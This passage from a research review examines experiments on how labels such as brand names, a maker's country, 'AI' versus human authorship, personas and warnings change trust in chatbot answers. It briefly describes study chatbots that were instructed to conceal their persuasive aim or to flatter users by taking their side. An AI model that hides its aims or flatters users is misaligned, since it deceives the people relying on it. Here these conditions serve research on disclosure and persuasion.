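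Most of the ranking tasks were easy to check. Students looked for a dude ranch's homepage or the name of New York's tallest mountain, and they could often recognise the right page when they saw it. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (2007) compared searches for a particular website with searches for a piece of information. The right website was fairly obvious from its description, but the right result was less obvious when people wanted information, and they tried the top results even if these seemed less relevant. This fits the elaboration likelihood model's prediction for people who lack the ability to check, and it suggests that experiments with easy tasks understate how much a trusted name matters on hard ones. Searchers in all these studies also had about ten results to compare, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about warfarin usually gets one answer and no others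 that might reveal a mistake.

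## Experiments that change the named AI system, its maker or its country

No published experiment seems to have shown people the same answer under both the name of a real AI company (such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or China's DeepSeek) and an unknown name. The closest experiments changed a system's name and role together, varied the country of an invented company, or gave people new information about a real company.

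### ChatGPT against an "AI nurse"

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, ran an experiment much like the warfarin example. They showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which a fictional patient asks for health advice. They randomly assigned each participant to read that the adviser was a licensed human nurse answering through an online patient portal, an "AI nurse" (a custom system trained on medical data) or ChatGPT (a general-purpose system from OpenAI). The advice did not depend on which adviser was named.

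In one conversation the patient wanted to lower their cholesterol, and in another they had chest discomfort and wondered whether to go to the emergency room. About half the participants read advice most people would expect, such as eating less saturated fat or going to the emergency room at once. The rest read accurate advice that sounded wrong. It endorsed full-fat dairy alongside fewer carbohydrates, or recommended treating acid reflux because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

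Participants rated the advice's credibility from 1 to 5. The human nurse's advice averaged 3.53, ChatGPT's 3.21 and the AI nurse's 3.13. Both AI systems scored clearly lower than the human nurse, but the small gap between the two AI systems could be due to chance. Expected advice averaged 3.46 and surprising advice 3.12. The researchers found no interaction between source and type of advice, so the human nurse's lead was about the same for both types.

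Landrum and colleagues conclude that the message matters more than the source, but their figures support this for only one of the two questions they asked. The table shows how much of the variation in people's answers was associated with the source and how much with the message, setting aside the other factors. The percentages are calculated from the paper's reported test statistics and include a third conversation, about freezing eggs to have children later, in which the advice was neutral or leaned conservative or liberal.

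| Conversation and question | Source | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Diet and chest pain: how credible is the advice? | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Diet and chest pain: should the patient follow it? | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Egg freezing: how credible is the advice? | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Egg freezing: should the patient follow it? | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Source and message mattered about equally for credibility, but the message mattered two to four times as much as the source when people decided whether the patient should follow the advice, possibly because that decision makes people think about what happens if the advice is wrong. Someone can find the reflux explanation fairly credible and still want the patient to go to hospital. The preference for following expected advice was indeed larger for chest pain (0.41 points on a four-point scale) than for diet (0.16).

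These percentages also depend on which versions the researchers chose to compare. Including plainly dangerous advice would probably have increased the message's share, and replacing the nurse with an anonymous stranger might have increased the source's share. Almost all of the source effect is a difference between a human and an AI, so it provides little evidence about the effect of naming one AI company rather than another.

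The message effect also doesn't measure how well participants could tell good advice from bad, because all the advice was accurate. Participants rated good advice lower when it sounded odd. The warfarin patient faces the reverse problem. Most people would expect to be told to take ibuprofen for a sore back, so the same habit would make the wrong answer more believable.

Only the comparison between ChatGPT and the AI nurse bears on brand, and it is hard to interpret because the two labels differ in both name and role. ChatGPT had a famous name but no medical role, and the AI nurse had a medical role but no known maker. For example, if an unknown general chatbot would have scored 2.9, and a famous name and a nurse's role each added 0.3 points, ChatGPT and the AI nurse would both score 3.2. The experiment would then show no difference even though both brand and persona mattered. Landrum and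 colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's reputation may have made up for its lack of specialisation, and that people may already think general AI systems know about health. Adding an unknown general chatbot and a "ChatGPT nurse" would separate the effects of brand and persona.

The near-tie isn't very precise either. Within the margin of error, ChatGPT could be about 0.2 points ahead of the AI nurse, which is half the human nurse's lead over it.

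Some participants did respond differently to the two AI labels. People who doubted doctors and trusted their own judgement about health tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18). This attitude had no clear relation to how they rated ChatGPT (−0.04). Landrum and colleagues did not predict this pattern, so another study would need to confirm it. If it holds, an average across all participants could hide the fact that a label attracts some readers and puts off others.

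The researchers also removed anyone who could not correctly identify the adviser during the study. Their results therefore describe people who noticed the label, and probably overstate its effect on readers who pay less attention. If one adviser was easier to remember than another, removing these people also made the three groups less comparable.

### An American or a Chinese maker

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, kept the assistant's role the same and changed its maker's country. They told some of their 403 participants, all US adults, that a newly released language model was DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, and told the others that it was ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. Participants then debated the model for three rounds on either whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media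 makes people stupid. They were all actually debating GPT-4o, an OpenAI model instructed to argue against whatever the participant believed.

Participants rated their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100 before and after the debate. When ratings were scored so that higher numbers were closer to the model's side, the average rose from 25.4 to 35.8. This shift did not differ significantly between the American and Chinese labels.

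A study with too few people can also miss a real difference, so Liu and colleagues ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out differences larger than a chosen size. They chose a Cohen's d of 0.28, the smallest effect they had enough participants to detect reliably, and the data ruled out anything larger. Individual shifts had a typical spread of about 18 points, so a d of 0.28 is about 5 points, or half the average shift. The study therefore shows that the Chinese label did not halve the model's persuasiveness, but the label could still have reduced it by a quarter.

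Liu and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of 12, meaning the data are 12 times as likely if the label makes no difference as if it makes one. Their approximation assumes that if the label does make a difference, a large one is quite likely, so the figure is weaker evidence against a small difference than it appears.

The transcripts showed the same pattern. Another AI model, which was not told which label the participant had seen, scored how far each of the 1,209 messages agreed with the debated statement. People moved towards the position of the model they were talking to by almost exactly the same amount under both labels, and this time the data ruled out a difference larger than d = 0.20. Only 10 messages insulted the AI or its origin, 6 addressed to the model labelled Chinese and 4 to the one labelled American.

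The label did affect what people said about the model before they talked to it. They gave the Chinese model, ZhengheAI, lower scores for what Liu and colleagues call human-like trust, which covers whether the model seems sincere and cares about its users (d = 0.26). This lower trust did not detectably reduce the model's influence on them. Scores for competence were practically identical, perhaps partly because the descriptions called both models state of the art and praised both as examples of their country's innovation.

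Liu and colleagues excluded 40 people who could not recall the model's name or country after the debate. This makes the lack of an effect more convincing, because everyone who remained knew which country the model supposedly came from. A similar rule probably made the label look more important in the nurse experiment.

The experiment used invented names for both companies, so it tests the effect of national origin and not of an earned reputation. A company that has just released its first model has little reputation to lose, whether it is American or Chinese. DeepSeek's name, by contrast, reminds people of its products and press coverage as well as its country.

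The topics may have mattered too. China has no obvious stake in whether Americans think social media makes people stupid. Liu and colleagues note that the label might have a larger effect in a debate about trade or Taiwan, where a Chinese company's model could be arguing for China's interests. The model was also polite throughout, and they suggest that people might start to care about its origin if it became manipulative or made false claims.

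### Changing what people know about ChatGPT

An experiment can also keep a well-known AI system's name and change its reputation. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) did this with ChatGPT and 2,144 US adults in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change their mind over three rounds of discussion.

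Before the conversation, one group read nothing about ChatGPT and another read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The last group read the same partisan warning plus facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the party they opposed. Republicans read that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. The information was all true, which shows how easily someone can make the same company look partisan in either direction.

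| What participants read first | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same warning, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The general warning had almost no effect. With no warning, 34% of participants gave up the mistaken belief entirely, compared with 22% of those who read the partisan warning and the facts about Altman.

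These results are the best evidence so far that a real AI product's reputation changes how much people believe it. They are less informative about the company behind it, because adding the facts about Altman increased the loss of persuasion by only 5 percentage points, and the uncertainty around the estimate for each warning is much larger (9% to 35% for the plain warning and 16% to 40% for the longer one). Most of the effect seems to come from the claim about ChatGPT's training data.

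The participants' response may have been reasonable. Someone who learns that a source leans against her party has a reason to discount its claims about tax or immigration, but if she learns only that AI can be biased, she doesn't know which way to adjust. But ChatGPT always argued for the economists' view here, so discounting its answers left more people with a mistaken belief. The same warning might have protected them if ChatGPT had argued for the mistaken belief. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test that case, so it is unclear whether the warning made people more discerning or only harder to persuade.

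Participants who read the longer warning wrote more and argued back more, even though the researchers had expected that they might use the warning as a shortcut and stop engaging with ChatGPT. As in the answering-machine experiment, the source mattered even to people who engaged closely. The warning's effect did not clearly depend on how much participants said they knew about the topic, although under the elaboration likelihood model one would expect a larger effect on people who know less.

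In a conversation, unlike a fixed text, the answers depend on what participants write. People who argued more with ChatGPT received different answers, so the answer content differed between groups even though the model was the same. Some of the lost persuasion may have come from the different course the conversations took. Liu and colleagues' debates have the same weakness in principle, though participants there behaved very similarly under both labels.

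A partisan warning reduced persuasion, but a Chinese label apparently did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that Americans may feel more immediate hostility towards the opposing party than towards a distant rival country. Another possible explanation is that the partisan warning gave people a specific reason to expect slanted answers about economic policy, while the Chinese label gave them no such reason to doubt an argument about social media. The two results may also be compatible. A 28% loss in Liu and colleagues' experiment would be about 3 points out of 10, and their equivalence test excluded only differences above 5 points. With 403 participants, the experiment would fail to detect a 3-point difference more often than not.

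He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested chatbots that actually leaned left or right. The 705 US participants rated how much they trusted political headlines, checked the headlines with a chatbot, then rated them again. The left-leaning chatbot drew on outlets such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC and the right-leaning one on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart, though both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Participants saw examples of these outlets before they started.

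Both chatbots lowered trust in false headlines about equally, whatever the participant's politics. But when a true headline was politically distant from the participant, trust in it rose less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant. Participants changed their ratings even when the chatbot's verdict was wrong or inconclusive.

He and colleagues changed the answers along with the label, so the small effect of political leaning they found may not contradict DiGiuseppe and Robison's result. Each chatbot cited different articles and followed different instructions for framing its reply. Distrust of the source might have lowered belief while the cited evidence raised it, and the experiment would show only the net effect. People may also accept a short verdict on a headline, with sources attached, more readily than an attempt to change their political beliefs.

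### When the maker's country bears on the question

If relevance explains part of the difference, a maker's country should matter most when the question is about that country. *The Domestic AI Advantage* (*Journal of Consumer Behaviour*, 2026) reports this pattern in four studies. Consumers were more willing to adopt content from a domestic AI than from a foreign one when the content was about their own country, but had no preference when it was about a foreign country. The article attributes this to a belief that domestic AI is better at domestic matters, and reports that the advantage shrank when the foreign AI tried to adapt to the local market.

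This resembles the earlier finding that a brand's reputation helps a new product only where people see some fit between the brand and the product. It differs from Liu and colleagues' result, in which American participants doubted the Chinese model's goodwill but not its competence. The consumers in *The Domestic AI Advantage* favoured domestic AI because they thought it more competent. Both results can be true, because knowing a country well is a narrower skill than being good at language tasks in general. A Spanish reader could sensibly prefer a Spanish company's assistant for Spanish tax questions and have no preference for questions about drug interactions. The reader could still be wrong, because a foreign company's model may know Spanish tax law better.

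Patriotism and fear of a rival can also affect judgements where local knowledge is irrelevant. *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, a study described by Edmund Cheng, attributed the same model to the participants' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. It concludes that people judge an AI system by its geopolitical identity as well as its capabilities. The open-source label provides a neutral comparison, which Hovland and Weiss lacked. Another experiment in the same project found that messages about a technological threat made people feel less positive about a foreign AI system, so the effect of a country label may change with the news even if the company and its product stay the same.

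Outside experiments, Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* reports that Chinese users' trust in DeepSeek and ChatGPT is linked to national identity, but those users know both the products and the countries they come from.

### Comparing answers with the names showing

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, had 24 undergraduates who had taken or were taking a digital logic course compare answers from GPT, Claude and Gemini to ten questions about circuits. The students chose which two models to compare and knew which model had written each answer.

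The students preferred GPT's answers most often and also judged them correct most often. An AI judge compared the answers with the official solutions and found that none of the models had answered any of the first seven questions correctly. In 68% of their judgements on those seven questions, the students rated a wrong answer as correct. Over all ten questions, Gemini had three correct answers and GPT and Claude had two each, so the students' favourite was not the most accurate, although a difference of one question is weak evidence that Gemini is better.

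Thota and colleagues left the names of the AI systems visible, partly to capture the influence of brand recognition, but their design cannot show how much of GPT's popularity came from its famous name. The answers also differed in content, length and style. Students rated GPT's answers as the most consistent and the most confident, and they could have preferred them for those reasons without knowing which system wrote them. They could also have given GPT high marks for consistency because they already liked it, which would be a halo effect.

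Letting students choose the pairs can also distort the total vote counts. Suppose all 24 students compare two models on a question, and GPT appears in 20 of those pairs while Claude and Gemini appear in 14 each. If every model wins half of its comparisons, GPT gets 10 votes and the others get 7 each. GPT would look like the favourite only because more students picked it for comparison. Familiarity with the name could well explain why they picked it, but that would affect which assistant people try, not whether they believe what it tells them.

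The study also used models from different tiers. It used GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but for Claude it used Haiku, Anthropic's name for its smaller and faster models. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) argues that labels such as "pro" and "mini" may act like a placebo, a treatment that works only because people expect it to. It cites an experiment by Kosch and colleagues in which people who believed a word-puzzle system was adapting to them expected to perform better. A student who sees "Pro" beside one answer and "Haiku" beside another could be responding to the tier, the company or a real difference in quality.

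A choice experiment could better isolate the appeal of a name. Researchers would ask people to choose between invented services that randomly combine a provider, a performance score and a monthly price. If people chose a famous provider with a score of 70 as often as a government service with a score of 80, the famous name would be worth 10 points of performance to them. A team has registered such an experiment with US adults, covering ChatGPT, Gemini and a public AI service, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The experiment would measure which service people want to use when they are told how well each performs, so even good results would not show how people judge an answer whose quality they must work out for themselves.

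Thota and colleagues could have tested whether GPT's name affected the students' judgements by hiding the names from some students and swapping them for other students, so that Gemini's answer appeared under GPT's name. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) swapped names this way among ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but its judges were AI models.

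A version with human readers would need far more than 24 people. Suppose a famous name raises acceptance from 60% to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 1,500 people for each name if each person reads one answer. They would need about 12,000 people in all to detect whether the name raises acceptance of correct answers by 5 percentage points more than it raises acceptance of wrong ones.

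## Experiments that label the same text as human or AI

Many more experiments have compared an "AI" label with a human one than have compared one AI company with another. Their results are still relevant to company names because most people probably see a bigger difference between a person and a machine than between two chatbots. If labeling an answer "AI" instead of human barely changes what people believe, changing the company's name will often change it even less. This is only a rule of thumb, since a company can have a reputation for something specific, such as political bias, that the word "AI" doesn't convey.

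### Lower ratings for the same words

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people the same answers to four patients' questions, on subjects such as giving up smoking and acid reflux. ChatGPT drafted the answers and a physician edited them. Participants read that the answers came from a physician, an AI chatbot or a physician working with AI.

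In the first of two experiments, people rated the answers as less reliable (d = 0.28) and less empathetic (d = 0.27) when they were labeled as coming from AI than when they were labeled as coming from a physician. With a d of 0.28, a random person from the physician group would give a higher rating than a random person from the AI group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. Answers labeled as coming from a physician working with AI scored no better than those labeled as coming from AI alone. Ratings of how easy the answers were to understand didn't differ, so the AI label did not lower every rating, as a halo effect might.

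The second experiment also asked people how willing they would be to follow the advice, and they were less willing when AI was said to be involved (d of at least 0.31). At the end, they could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers, and 19.3% of the physician group and 18.5% of the AI group did so. But saving a link shows curiosity about a service rather than readiness to act on its advice. With 410 people in each group, the data also can't rule out that the AI label reduced the share who saved the link by about six percentage points.

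In a German experiment from February 2024, 1,059 adults read the same account of nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed either to an invented chatbot called ChatAI or to a scientist with a professor's title. They rated the chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.11 out of 7 and the scientist's at 5.64, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The difference in how credible they found the information was smaller, at 4.96 against 5.38, or about a third of a standard deviation. Participants also rated the scientist as more objective. The researchers had expected the chatbot to do better, on the theory that people see machines as unbiased. Ratings of objectivity and trustworthiness were so closely related that they may both reflect the same general impression.

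These experiments held the text constant, but Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied both the text and its label. Their 142 participants used a 13-item questionnaire to rate their trust in answers about health written by health professionals or by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Answers from either source could be labelled as human or AI. Each participant saw both labels and did not know that a label could be false.

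| Average trust (1–5) | Labelled as from professionals | Labelled as from AI | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by professionals | 4.01 | 3.76 | 0.25 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 | 0.20 |

People trusted GPT-4's text slightly more than the professionals', but they trusted either text more when it was labeled as human. The label affected trust two to four times as much as the actual writer did. This ratio is weak evidence of how much content matters in general, because the researchers had checked GPT-4's answers against the professionals' and matched their length, which left only small differences for readers to notice. Seeing both labels may also have drawn participants' attention to them.

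*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) found a similar pattern with literature. In the study, 556 people compared passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles, with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. They chose the passage they thought matched the style better. One group saw no labels, another saw true labels, and a third saw swapped labels, so that GPT-4's passage carried Queneau's name.

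| Labels shown | GPT-4's passage chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| True | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

These figures fit an additive model of label and content almost exactly. On average, the two labelled groups chose GPT-4's text 54.7% of the time, so the text itself added about 5 points to an even split. The label raised or lowered that share by about 7 points. If the two effects simply add, unlabelled readers should choose GPT-4's text 54.7% of the time, and they chose it 55.3% of the time.

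The human label also named a celebrated author and his translator, while the AI label named a product, so some of the 7 points may come from Queneau's fame. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plain "human-authored" and "AI-authored" labels and found the same bias, but only with AI models as judges.

In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) had 846 participants choose between human and AI answers to popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow. Participants preferred the AI answers, and still did by a smaller margin when they knew which answers were AI's, despite what the title suggests. Knowing the source raised the odds of choosing the human answer by about 12%. For example, if 30% of participants would otherwise have chosen the human answer, about 32% would choose it with that knowledge.

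Even this small shift is uncertain. Parshakov and colleagues calculated their margins of error by grouping participants by gender, which gives only a few groups, and the method is reliable only with many. Researchers would usually group the answers by participant, since each person answered several questions.

### A penalty for AI or a bonus for humans

An experiment that compares only a human label with an AI label can't show which label changed the rating. Hovland and Weiss had the same problem when they compared Oppenheimer with *Pravda* as sources. Adding a group that sees no label helps, and in the studies that included one, most of the difference seems to have come from the human label.

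The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2023) described an experiment in which people who didn't know the source rated AI content above human content. The difference narrowed when they learned the source, mainly because they rated human content higher, not because they rated AI content lower. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 US adults to rate their trust in the writer of a set of online comments. Trust averaged 3.69 out of 5 when the label named a human, 2.93 when it named an AI and 2.83 when there was no label, so the AI label did not lower trust compared with no label.

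A doctor's name therefore probably raises trust in medical advice more than the word "AI" lowers it. Chatbot users already know that no doctor is answering, so the differences in trust found in the medical experiments overstate how much an "AI" notice would change their trust.

A label can also change what readers assume about a text without changing how they judge it. Todasco (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people a very short story labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or with no author given. On average, the label did not detectably change how they judged the story, although they thought the human-labelled stories had taken far longer to write. People who assumed more effort also enjoyed the story more, but the human label did not detectably raise enjoyment overall.

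### Persuasion under an AI label

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, measured beliefs as well as ratings. In 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support for one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes, before and after reading an argument for it. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. Some participants were told that an "expert AI model" had written the argument, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest weren't told who wrote it.

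The arguments raised support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. The AI label made them 1.04 points less persuasive than the human expert label and 0.11 points more persuasive than no label, and both differences could be due to chance. The margin of error is consistent with a moderate loss of persuasion compared with the human expert label (up to 2.9 points, or 30% of the average effect), but only a small loss compared with no label (up to 1.7 points).

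About 92% of participants who were shown a label believed it. When the researchers excluded those who did not, the AI label's disadvantage relative to the human label grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants, however, responded less to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points.

The label also gave most people new information, since only 31% of those who saw no author guessed that an AI had written the argument. In a chatbot conversation, a label usually tells people what they already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice, and another saw a card before the chat and a banner during it with an "AI-generated" label. Support rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it. An equivalence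 test ruled out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

At least 98% of people who were not shown a label already knew they were talking to an AI, and 29.5% of them falsely remembered seeing one. The label made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang combined 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 people. It found that AI and human communicators had similar effects on perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI had less effect on what people said they intended to do. Participants in the study by Reis and colleagues likewise said they were less willing to follow AI's advice, but saved the link about as often.

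Some experiments have conflicting results. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made health messages less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this effect. It also describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further if they thought they were talking to a person. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a similar experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which the model was about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to a person or an AI.

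### Why a distrusted source can still persuade

People can think less of a source and still find its argument convincing. Asking readers how reliable an answer is directs their attention to whoever gave it, but when they are asked whether colleges should pay athletes, they may recall the argument without thinking about its author. Hovland and Weiss offered a similar explanation for why a source's influence fades over a month. The same could happen within minutes if the question doesn't mention the source.

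The kind of message also matters. An argument gives readers reasons they can weigh for themselves, so it can keep much of its force whoever wrote it. With medical advice, readers often have to accept a recommendation they can't check, so the adviser's standing is a large part of the evidence. But policy arguments also contain facts that readers take on trust, so this explanation works only if people think AI gets such facts roughly right. Gallegos and colleagues' participants apparently did, since they rated the arguments as equally accurate under every label.

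Gallegos and colleagues found no detectable effect of the labels on either accuracy ratings or persuasion, so their study doesn't show ratings falling while persuasion holds up. Part of the conflict with the medical studies may therefore come from the wording of the labels. Calling the AI an "expert" could have removed the disadvantage that a plain "AI-supported chatbot" had against a doctor. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence that a label can affect ratings without affecting persuasion. They measured both in the same people, and a Chinese label lowered trust in a model's sincerity without detectably weakening its arguments.

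Images are different because who or what made them affects their value as evidence. A photograph of a flood is a reason to believe there was a flood, but a generated picture is not. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and reduced people's stated willingness to share the posts by 0.15 and 0.11.

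A classroom experiment also found that labels affected images and conversation differently, though its evidence is much weaker. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, tracked the eyes of 60 students at a high school in Henan, China, as they looked at replies from social media bots and at news posts with AI-generated pictures. One group saw no labels, another saw simple AI labels, and a third saw more detailed ones. The simple label raised trust in the bots and willingness to interact with them, but lowered trust in the news posts. The detailed label on the pictures, which also urged caution, made students less willing to share the posts.

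Only 54 questionnaires were usable, or about 18 per group. With groups this small, a comparison can reliably detect only differences of nearly a full standard deviation, so smaller effects would usually be missed, and those that reach significance are likely to be exaggerated. Chen and colleagues also tested many outcomes, so some chance findings are likely. Because the detailed picture label combined an explanation with a warning, we can't tell which of them made students reluctant to share.

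### Notices that go beyond "AI"

A notice can give people a reason for doubt as well as naming the source. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a third group saw the AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to hide its aim. Support then rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. Participants argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot. Their distrust also spread to the campaign that had deployed it, which they judged more harshly and for which they supported stronger penalties.

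The instructions revealed an aim, a method and an attempt at concealment, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered most. People may have reacted mainly to the concealment. A notice that stated a persuasive aim and hid nothing might have reduced trust in the chatbot less.

A vaguer warning had less effect in an experiment on flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. One group saw no notice. A second saw a notice that the chatbot was AI, which had no detectable effect on any outcome. A third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning with a sentence about the harm this can do.

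Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals (d = 0.18 and 0.16) and in its performance (d = 0.11 for both). Neither clearly changed how strongly people believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI but not how much it influences them.

Their figures support the first half of this better than the second. The two warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, close to the 0.11 drop in trust in performance. Only the 0.11 drop was statistically significant, but differences this small between the three figures could easily be chance. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. They tested two warnings on two outcomes and ruled out a benefit of that size in only one of the four cases, the effect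 of the longer warning on making amends. No group talked to a neutral chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much influence there was for a warning to remove.

Telling people that a chatbot *may* flatter them lets each user think that their own conversation is an exception. The campaign chatbot's instructions did not allow that interpretation. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general and partisan warnings about ChatGPT showed the same contrast. The tasks also differ, and people may be more reluctant to discount a chatbot that agrees with them than one that disagrees.

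Warnings about a chatbot's data can have just as little effect. In October 2023 the team that ran the German sunscreen experiment showed 508 adults a conversation with ChatAI. Some also saw a disclaimer that its data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It slightly lowered their ratings of its objectivity, but by less than the minimum the researchers had set for a meaningful effect. Although 55% of participants failed a question about what they had been told, excluding them didn't change the result. Trust was much more strongly related to general attitudes towards chatbots than to the disclaimer.

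### Telling sound arguments from fallacies

Most of these experiments can't show whether a label changes how much readers respond to the quality of a text, because they used either advice that was all accurate or policy arguments with no agreed right answer. *Label Over Logic?* comes closest to testing this, since half of its comments contained a logical fallacy.

After a short introduction to fallacies, each participant rated 32 comments on news stories for logical accuracy, on a scale of 1 to 5. The flawed comments covered eight common errors, including the false dilemma (pretending there are only two options) and the appeal to tradition. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels. People had actually written the comments with AI assistance.

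Sound comments scored about the same under every label, averaging 3.84 overall. The last column is 3.84 minus each rating of the flawed comments, so it only approximates the gap within each group.

| Stated writer | Rating of flawed comments | Gap from sound comments |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| AI | 2.53 | 1.31 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 1.25 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 0.47 |
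| Human | 3.35 | 0.49 |

The human label reduced the gap between ratings of good and bad reasoning by about two-thirds. It raised ratings of bad reasoning substantially but had little effect on ratings of good reasoning, as in the "duller reading" pattern for an invented brand. People spotted fallacies about as well with the AI label as with no label.

The two groups whose label put a human first also finished faster, in about 25 minutes compared with 28 for the others. Nahar and colleagues suggest that these groups used the label as a shortcut instead of examining the reasoning. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, but the time difference alone doesn't show that faster reading caused the higher ratings. Participants under the human label were about as confident in their judgements as those under the AI label, so they gave no sign of knowing they were missing more.

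This label effect is harder to justify than the one on medical advice, because readers had everything they needed to judge the reasoning on the screen. An ordinary halo effect doesn't explain the result well, because it should have raised the ratings of sound comments too. Readers may have been more charitable to a person, filling in a missing step that they would not fill in for a machine.

The effect is also surprisingly large. The human label raised ratings of flawed comments by almost a point compared with no label, while the labels in Sun and colleagues' health experiment moved trust by less than a quarter of a point on a scale of the same length. Each group had only about 100 people, so the result needs repeating, although it held among the 415 participants who correctly remembered their label.

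Landrum and colleagues used only accurate advice, so they could not have seen a human label make people less likely to reject wrong answers. Nobody seems to have repeated the fallacy test with AI companies' names.

The test also differs from most questions people ask a chatbot, because participants knew to look for fallacies and could find them without outside knowledge. The wrong answer about warfarin may contain no fallacy, so a reader who examines its reasoning closely could still take the ibuprofen.

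## Experiments that change the assistant's persona

A persona is harder to change on its own than a label, because an assistant shows most of its character through its words. Some experimenters have scripted each persona's answers so that they contain the same facts. Others have given chatbots different instructions and let people talk to them, but then the content of the answers can change along with the manner.

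### Role and expertise

*A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design* (Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues, 2026) tested personas for a chatbot that invites women to book breast cancer screening. In late 2022, 494 Black women in the United States watched short animations of the chatbot's scripted messages. Some saw a Black primary care doctor and others saw a Black breast cancer survivor. Both personas were named Ebony, and each had a direct version and a polite version. A control group saw the same facts about breast cancer with no name, face or first-person language.

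Trust averaged 3.71 out of 5 for the doctor, 3.68 for the survivor and 3.54 for the control. The difference between the doctor and the control was barely statistically significant, and a test of all five versions together found no significant differences. The doctor scored only 0.03 higher than the survivor, so the medical title added almost no trust beyond any that came from having a named character. ChatGPT and the "AI nurse" were also nearly tied.

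The women also rated how likely they were to book a mammogram through the chatbot. The doctor persona scored 3.72, the survivor 3.48 and the control about 3.5. The difference between the doctor and the control could be due to chance. The experiment did not measure reliance.

The scripts also differed in more than the role. The survivor said that a mammogram had saved her life, which can't be true of a chatbot, and several women objected. "She is just a chatbot," one wrote. Eleven women in the doctor groups and five in the survivor groups called the chatbot's name stereotypical, patronising or otherwise inappropriate. The name may have offset some of the trust that the doctor's title added. The comparison of polite and direct messages shows little, because the women didn't find the polite version noticeably more polite.

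An assistant can also suggest expertise through its style. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) had 57 people read a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health. The scientific version used technical terms, statistics and expert sources, while the friendly version used emojis, jokes and chatty language. Neither stated a role, but when other people rated the scripts, two-thirds saw the scientific assistant as a health expert, compared with a quarter for the friendly one. In both versions, one of the three answers contained a factual error, and the links beside each answer led to accurate pages.

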